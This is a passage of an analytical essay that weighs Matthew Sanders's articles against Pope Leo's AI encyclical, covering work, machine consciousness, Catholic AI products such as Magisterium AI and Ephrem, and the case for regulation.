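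Sanders again relies on the heads of AI companies when he discusses the risk to jobs. He cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who expected most white-collar tasks to be automated within 12 to 18 months. But he says the pope's concern holds "whatever one makes of the exact timing", which is a better use of such forecasts than he made in London.

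Sanders applies subsidiarity to the power of digital platforms. He quotes Leo's observation that large economic and technological actors, with "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", have replaced the state as the highest level in the digital world. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* calls this observation shrewd, though it finds the chapter on AI uneven. Sanders concludes that the Church's answer to concentrated power is "not simply more central control", and that Catholics should strengthen families, schools, parishes and serious journalism.

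Subsidiarity also calls for a larger body to act where smaller ones cannot do the job. A parish, for example, cannot inspect a recommendation algorithm or make a company change one. Leo asks for regulation too. Sanders's word "simply" leaves room for this, but all his examples are local.

Neither article mentions weapons or war, to which Leo devoted a chapter. The archdiocese did not ask about them, and few parishioners will ever have to make decisions about autonomous drones. But the omission changes the meaning of Leo's main image, "disarming" AI. In Sanders's articles it refers to how a person uses AI at home and at work, whereas Leo also had armies and governments in mind.

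### How much of his Edinburgh list did Leo cover?

Sanders raised five issues in Edinburgh in September 2025: work, relationships, concentrated power, machine consciousness and transhumanism. His Toronto articles return to all of them except transhumanism. Leo takes up all five, though not always in the way Sanders had hoped.

Leo gives his fullest answer to transhumanism. He discusses it by name, along with posthumanism, and offers an alternative. Fr Michael Baggot, a bioethicist in Rome, told the National Catholic Register that the pope does not entirely dismiss transhumanists' aspirations but thinks they settle for too little, since Christians hope to share in God's own nature and not merely to go on living. Nathan Labenz had raised with Sanders the case of a drug that gives people a thousand healthy years. On Leo's account, it would be a mistake to look to the drug for salvation. It is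 harder to say whether a Catholic could take it as medicine, because Leo also approves of relieving illness, and most of what makes old age hard is illness.

Leo also traces bias to the people who design systems and the culture they work in. On concentrated power, he argues that private owners should not have sole control of data. His point about the fading desire for human company goes further than the warning about simulated empathy in *Antiqua et Nova*.

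Sanders got less of what he had asked for on work than on any other issue. On 20 May he had said that the Church lacked a document for "the post-work worker". Leo treats unemployment as a problem and forced inactivity as a harm, which is advice for a society that can still prevent them. Sanders expects mass unemployment to come anyway, and he ends his later article with his own message for that world. As machines do more, he writes, people are "being handed back the thing we were made for", which is "not production, but sanctification". He presents this as the task the pope has set, but the hope is his own, and it is in tension with Leo's warning that the loss of work impoverishes people.

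Sanders had more success with his request for a vision of human flourishing. He told the National Catholic Register that Leo had given AI builders a better measure of progress than output, because Leo judged flourishing by how people care for others, not by how far they optimise their abilities. He told Deseret News that addressing the guardrails human beings need to flourish was "exactly what the encyclical accomplished". He had predicted a high-level reminder of what life is for in November, and much of the text fits that description.

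### Can a machine feel anything?

Sanders singled out one disagreement between the encyclical and Olah, who helped launch it. Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences, body or moral conscience, and "do not feel joy or pain". Olah told the same audience that his team keeps finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things inside its models, including signs of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what this meant.

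An internal state "functionally" mirrors fear if it does in the model roughly what fear does in a person, for instance by steering the model away from certain responses. That doesn't settle whether the model feels anything, so Olah's findings and Leo's statement could both be true. Olah and Leo still differ over whether the question is open, since Olah asked for "ongoing discernment" on a question Leo had already answered.

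Sanders raised the matter "with care", praised Olah's honesty and sided with the pope. He argues that "a simulation of an inner life is not a soul", and that a system can produce behaviour resembling human emotions without having them.

This does not fully answer what Olah said. Olah was reporting on the inside of the models, where such a state could be found even if nothing in the model's behaviour revealed it. Having feelings is also different from having a soul like ours. Catholics have long accepted that animals suffer, although they do not believe that animals have a human's spiritual soul. If a machine without such a soul could also suffer, Sanders's sentence would be true and Leo's would be false.

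Sanders could have made a better case from Olah's own statement that the models are made "from our words". A system that learns from human writing probably needs some internal representation of fear to write convincingly about frightened people, and that representation might closely mirror fear without the system being afraid. This would explain the findings but not settle whether the models have feelings, since a sceptic about human feelings could explain brains in a similar way.

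Sanders has also become firmer about machine consciousness. In November 2025 he declined to rule out a conscious machine in the future. Leo's statement is in the present tense, so Sanders could accept it and keep his earlier view. But in the later Toronto article, Sanders says that a model can describe sorrow but not mourn, and generate a blessing but not bless, and that these "are not gaps that the next version will close", which is a prediction about future machines. He does not say what changed his mind, or whether Catholics now have the agreed definition of consciousness that he had said they lacked.

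In 2025 he had also proposed "Theological Turing Tests" to approach the question of machine consciousness. Turing's original test judges a machine by its answers. If the theological version does the same, it conflicts with Sanders's current view that no imitation of an inner life, however good, shows that there is one. Neither result could then count against his view, because even a pass would show only that the machine simulates well.

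A test that looked inside the machine, as Olah's team does, would avoid that difficulty, but it couldn't settle the question if doctrine had already fixed the answer. Whether it has depends on how one reads Leo. The reviewer in First Things thinks his declaration on the nature of AI should guide Catholics "in all times and places". If so, no evidence could count against it, and a test would at most help people understand the teaching or show them how easily a machine can fool them. Larrey's remark that statements about the technology soon go out of date suggests that Leo was instead describing the systems of 2026 in the light of a permanent teaching about the human person. Catholics can give an encyclical great weight and still expect later popes to revise its judgements of fact.

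The test would be worth running only on the second reading, and Sanders would then have to say in advance which result would count in the machine's favour. He writes that Olah's finding is "worth watching closely", but he does not say in either article what he would be watching for.

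## Does Sanders's case for building Catholic AI follow from the teaching?

After the encyclical appeared, Sanders told the National Catholic Register that Catholics did not have to wait for regulators to rein in other people's systems. "We need to build our own," he said. He argues, roughly, that the people who make a technology put their purposes into it, so whoever owns the "infrastructure of intelligence" has a large say in how everyone else lives. In his view, Catholics know what a human being is for, and this gives them "an obligation to build toward it", so they should make and own AI systems themselves.

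Leo agrees with the start of this argument, since he too denies that technology is neutral and worries about the power of private companies. Leo also tells developers, in a passage Amundson quotes, to embed values in their projects, with transparency and "responsibility toward affected communities", so a Catholic who builds AI this way is doing something he asks for.

But an obligation to build towards human flourishing does not by itself require anyone to build AI. Someone could meet it by drafting safety rules or by organising the workers who label data. Sanders's own advice in Toronto was that each person has a different section of Nehemiah's wall to build. An alternative product can also do only so much, because many of the systems that worried Francis and Leo are ones that people never choose. If a bank's software refuses a woman a mortgage, owning better software at home does not help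 her, and she needs a rule that makes the bank explain the decision.

A more radical objection came from Catholics who share Sanders's starting point. New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, which appeared shortly after Christmas as a reply to his Soho lecture, argues that the chatbot is itself a design choice that carries a vision of humanity. Longbeard changes the texts the machine draws on, but the user is still talking to something that cannot hold a conversation. The essay calls this irrational even for people who know they are using a machine. It describes Magisterium AI greeting the writer with "Good morning!" and wishing him peace, though there was no person there to mean it. On this view, teaching the faith takes a witness who stands behind the words. The essay also questions how Sanders got from Leo's remark that intelligence finds its meaning in love to the conclusion that Catholics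 must build tools like Magisterium AI. That conclusion would follow only if directing the technology towards love meant making a chatbot.

Sanders cannot easily dismiss this, since he agrees that a tool carries its makers' purposes. His best reply is a distinction he drew in Soho. Many commercial chatbots, he said, are roundabouts that keep people circling, while Magisterium AI is an off-ramp that gives an answer, points to the texts and sends the user back to the real world. New Polity gives too little weight to this difference, which is one of design as well as content. Asking a library catalogue a question in a full sentence is not obviously a sham conversation. The greeting and the good wishes are harder to defend, but Longbeard could remove them and keep the product.

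The essay also points out that Catholics have produced their own newspapers, radio and television for generations, while the faith has declined in the West and grown fastest in places that got each new medium last. The writer admits that Catholic media may have slowed the decline, so the comparison proves little. But it does show that the faith can decline even where Catholics have their own media, so Sanders proves little by reporting that people use Magisterium AI in over 165 countries. He also told the Soho audience about a Brazilian software developer who began using it to challenge the Church and is now becoming Catholic. This is evidence that the tool can have an effect, but only from one person, whom Longbeard has since hired.

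The objection largely doesn't apply to one of Longbeard's newer projects, because nobody has to talk to it. According to Amundson, Magisterium AI now publishes statistics on every country and diocese, including Mass attendance and finances. Sanders hopes lay Catholics will use them to see where their help is needed.

### Ephrem, a Catholic model for the home

Ephrem, a forthcoming product, best illustrates Sanders's argument. In Soho, he described it as a small language model, one that can run on a laptop or a device at home instead of in a data centre. It would gather a family's calendar, emails, health records and financial documents and keep them in the house. He compared it to JARVIS, the assistant in the *Iron Man* films, which knows its owner's affairs and protects him.

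When a question is too hard for a small model, Ephrem would remove the user's name, location and identity, send the rest to a larger commercial model, and compare the reply with a collection of Church texts before showing it. If the reply conflicted with Catholic teaching, Ephrem would flag the conflict and show the Church's view beside it. In Sanders's example, the commercial model's reply presents suffering as meaningless, and Ephrem adds that Catholics believe suffering can be redemptive.

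He thinks the Church can afford to build such a model because good training text can make up for size. He cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core", a compact model that reasons well without absorbing the whole internet. Longbeard is preparing the text in Rome with the Pontifical Gregorian University. Robotic scanners turn the pages of old books and manuscripts, and a program called Vulgate AI converts the images into searchable data. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Longbeard trains models from scratch because fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, had not worked for its purposes.

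Sanders calls all this subsidiarity because it moves control of AI closer to the family. He said in Soho that people become "digital serfs" if three or four corporations hold everyone's data and set the moral limits of AI's answers. A family with Ephrem would own its data and decide what left the house.

The plan would give families real protection, but less than Sanders suggests. Suppose a woman asks whether doctors should go on feeding her dying mother through a tube. Ephrem can remove both their names, but a useful answer depends on the mother's age, illness, medication and country, and those details together may identify her. Removing them too would make the answer worse. Ephrem must then check the reply on a subject it had found too hard to handle alone. Checking is often easier than answering, and Ephrem could probably catch a reply that openly called a sick person's life worthless,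 but it might well miss one that reached a bad conclusion through reasonable-sounding medical judgements.

The family would also still rely on the large companies for hard questions, and on Longbeard for Ephrem. Sanders described subsidiarity as leaving matters to the smallest "competent authority", and few households are competent to find out how a company trained its model.

Sanders's conclusion also favours his own business. His remarks to the Soho audience about other developers are a partial answer to this concern. He said Longbeard was not trying to be "the Google of the Church" but wanted to be a shipyard from which others could launch "a thousand ships". It has opened its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its system. He imagined a tool for canon lawyers, another for schools teaching Latin, and a mental health app that drew on the Desert Fathers, the early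 Christian hermits.

This would spread the work, and perhaps the profits, but not control in the same way, because a company that offers an API still chooses the model, the texts and the terms. If Longbeard changed any of them, the prayer app Hallow might start giving its users different answers. Sanders warns that the owners of infrastructure shape life for everyone who depends on it, and he told the same Soho audience, "We want to be the infrastructure." Letting anyone download and modify Longbeard's models would fit his views on concentrated power better than an API does.

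### Who chooses the texts?

Leo addresses the power of such owners in paragraph 107 of the encyclical. He writes that aligning AI with human values is not enough. There must also be a possibility of "openly discussing the ethical frameworks involved" and holding them to "shared standards of social justice" (quoted in Amundson).

Steven Umbrello, the Turin philosopher, told the National Catholic Register that this was the document's most original contribution. On his reading, Leo warns that alignment will not work if a few individuals and companies dictate the morality, because their moral vision then becomes an "invisible infrastructure" for everyone else. Umbrello does not think discussion alone is enough. He told Amundson that the real choice is between objective moral values and relativism, which leaves only power, and that the Catholic Church holds the fullness of the truth.

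A supporter of Catholic AI could take that as an endorsement. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the "objective function" of Catholic AI, the aim behind every design decision, is fidelity to the Church's teaching. Longbeard's engineers are supposed to follow a moral vision that anyone can look up, and Magisterium AI links to its sources. This openness counts in Sanders's favour, because a company that hides its moral assumptions fails Leo's test at the outset.

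But Leo's condition is that people can hold a moral framework to account, and a framework can be true without meeting it. Someone still has to turn Church teaching into a working system, and that involves choices because the Church's texts are less consistent than Sanders suggests. He told his Soho audience that they are "radically consistent" and do not contradict one another. In 2018, however, Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic belief, to call the death penalty inadmissible, where the previous version had allowed it in rare cases. Catholics dispute whether he developed the teaching or reversed it, but a model trained on both versions has both answers in its training data. Magisterium AI's flat "no" to the question about blessing people in same-sex relationships was the kind of error that can easily arise when a system finds an older text and misses a newer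 one, or gives the newer one too little weight.

To meet Leo's condition, Longbeard would probably have to publish the full list of its texts, say who decides what to include, and explain how its systems rank a council's decree against a theologian's opinion. It would also need a way for people to contest those decisions. Non-Catholics should be able to do so too, because Leo asks for "shared" standards and a Catholic hospital that used such a system would apply it to patients of every faith. This would not put doctrine to a vote, since a patient can accept that a Catholic hospital follows Catholic teaching and still object that its software gets that teaching wrong.

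Longbeard already has some outside scrutiny. WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* introduced Fr Michael Baggot, the bioethicist who welcomed Leo's treatment of transhumanism, as a member of Magisterium AI's scholarly advisory board. Theologians can catch mistakes that engineers would miss, but they are less well placed to speak for the people a system affects. In Soho, Sanders called the collection "curated" but did not say who curates it or how a user could dispute a choice.

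Umbrello suggested a further test to Amundson, taken from the encyclical's closing reflection on the Magnificat, Mary's song of praise in Luke's Gospel. He thinks Leo wants people to ask whether every AI system serves the person who has the least. Longbeard's free tier helps it meet that test. Ephrem may do worse, since a family would need a computer powerful enough to run it.

### Regulation and the race with China

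Leo also asks governments for robust regulation. Sanders does not oppose this. In Soho he said the answer to the dangers of AI was "not just" better regulation but formation, by which he meant teaching people to tell a good life from a counterfeit one. But he expects little from governments, mostly for the reasons he gives for why nobody has managed to pause AI development.

He told the audience that the average AI engineer in recent surveys put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at roughly 40%. He did not name the surveys, and such estimates vary enormously. He said that if a structural engineer gave those odds for a bridge, people would insist on closing it until it was safe, but Silicon Valley was adding lanes. He blamed the rivalry between the United States and China, each of which believes that if it slows down, the other will speed up. He thought China had a strong chance of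 winning because it led in open-source models, was expanding its power supply, and could collect data that Western privacy laws protect. He concluded, "We cannot count on governments to stop this acceleration."

This is a reasonable argument against expecting one country to pause alone, but a poor one for not waiting for regulators, because most regulation does not stop AI development. A government can make a bank explain its decisions, or make a company liable when its chatbot harms a child, without giving up the race to build the most capable model.

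Sanders called the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The usual way out is an agreement that both sides can check and enforce. If he is right, that is a good reason for the binding treaty that Francis requested in 2023. But Sanders may be too pessimistic. If the technology has a 40% chance of wrecking civilisation, even the winner might have been better off with a joint halt, and each government could prefer to hold back if it was sure the other would too. The obstacle would then be verification, which diplomats have worked on since the early nuclear treaties.

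Leo and Sanders agree that people cannot opt out of AI. The Jesuit Fr Robert Spitzer told the National Catholic Register that Leo thinks it unrealistic to ignore or reject a technology that already reaches into almost every part of life. But Leo has more confidence than Sanders in what people can still decide together. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who co-chairs the board that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, told the same paper that Leo regards the harms of AI as "far from inevitable". Leo's requests to governments would make little sense if he thought those harms were inevitable. Two states racing for supremacy also look much like Leo's Babel, which he describes as "a power that claims to dominate the heavens". His alternative to Babel is a people who work together.

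Sanders had told The Cognitive Revolution that the Church would probably have more success reminding people what civilisation is for than campaigning for rules the Trump administration would resist. But a pope also addresses other governments and later administrations, and he can remind people of that purpose and call for rules in the same document, as Leo did.

Sanders has since made a good argument for regulation. He told Amundson that some heads of the biggest AI companies are worried about what they are doing to jobs, and that the industry "desperately feels that some moral voice has to step in". They have children, he said, and do not want to be remembered as the people who broke the world. If owners who feel that way still cannot slow down, another owner with good intentions will face the same pressure, which rules that bind every competitor would relieve.

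By November 2026 Sanders sounded more confident. *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world* (Clarke, 2026), an interview for the Jesuit magazine America, quotes him as saying that moving ahead with the technology is "absolutely worth the risk". In Soho he had said that nobody could stop, but calling the risk worth taking implies that people should go ahead even if they could stop. He may think the benefits are large enough, since he had told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected humanity's future to be very bright and worried only about the transition. His claim is still hard to reconcile with the bridge comparison. Anyone who would close a bridge at 40% odds needs much better odds, or an enormous reward on the far side, before sending people across. Many of those people have no say, and Umbrello thinks Leo wants to put the poorest of them first.

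### What may come next from Rome

Fr Philip Larrey told Amundson that he expects "more pronouncements on AI", with the encyclical as their point of reference. Bishop William McGrattan of Calgary suggested that the Holy See could follow the encyclical with pastoral letters for particular fields, such as education and health care. He plans to study the encyclical with a network that Alberta's bishops set up in 2018 to bring together Catholic leaders from hospitals, schools and social services.

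Letters of that kind could settle some of what paragraph 107 leaves open, such as what a Catholic hospital should ask a supplier about its texts and who should hear a patient's complaint. They might therefore set conditions for Longbeard, whose founder has said he would be wary of Church leaders who became too specific. The document on the "post-work worker" that Sanders requested in London would cover a bigger subject, and a pope who wrote it would have to judge how likely a future without jobs is. A school or hospital choosing a system next year would find McGrattan's letters more useful.
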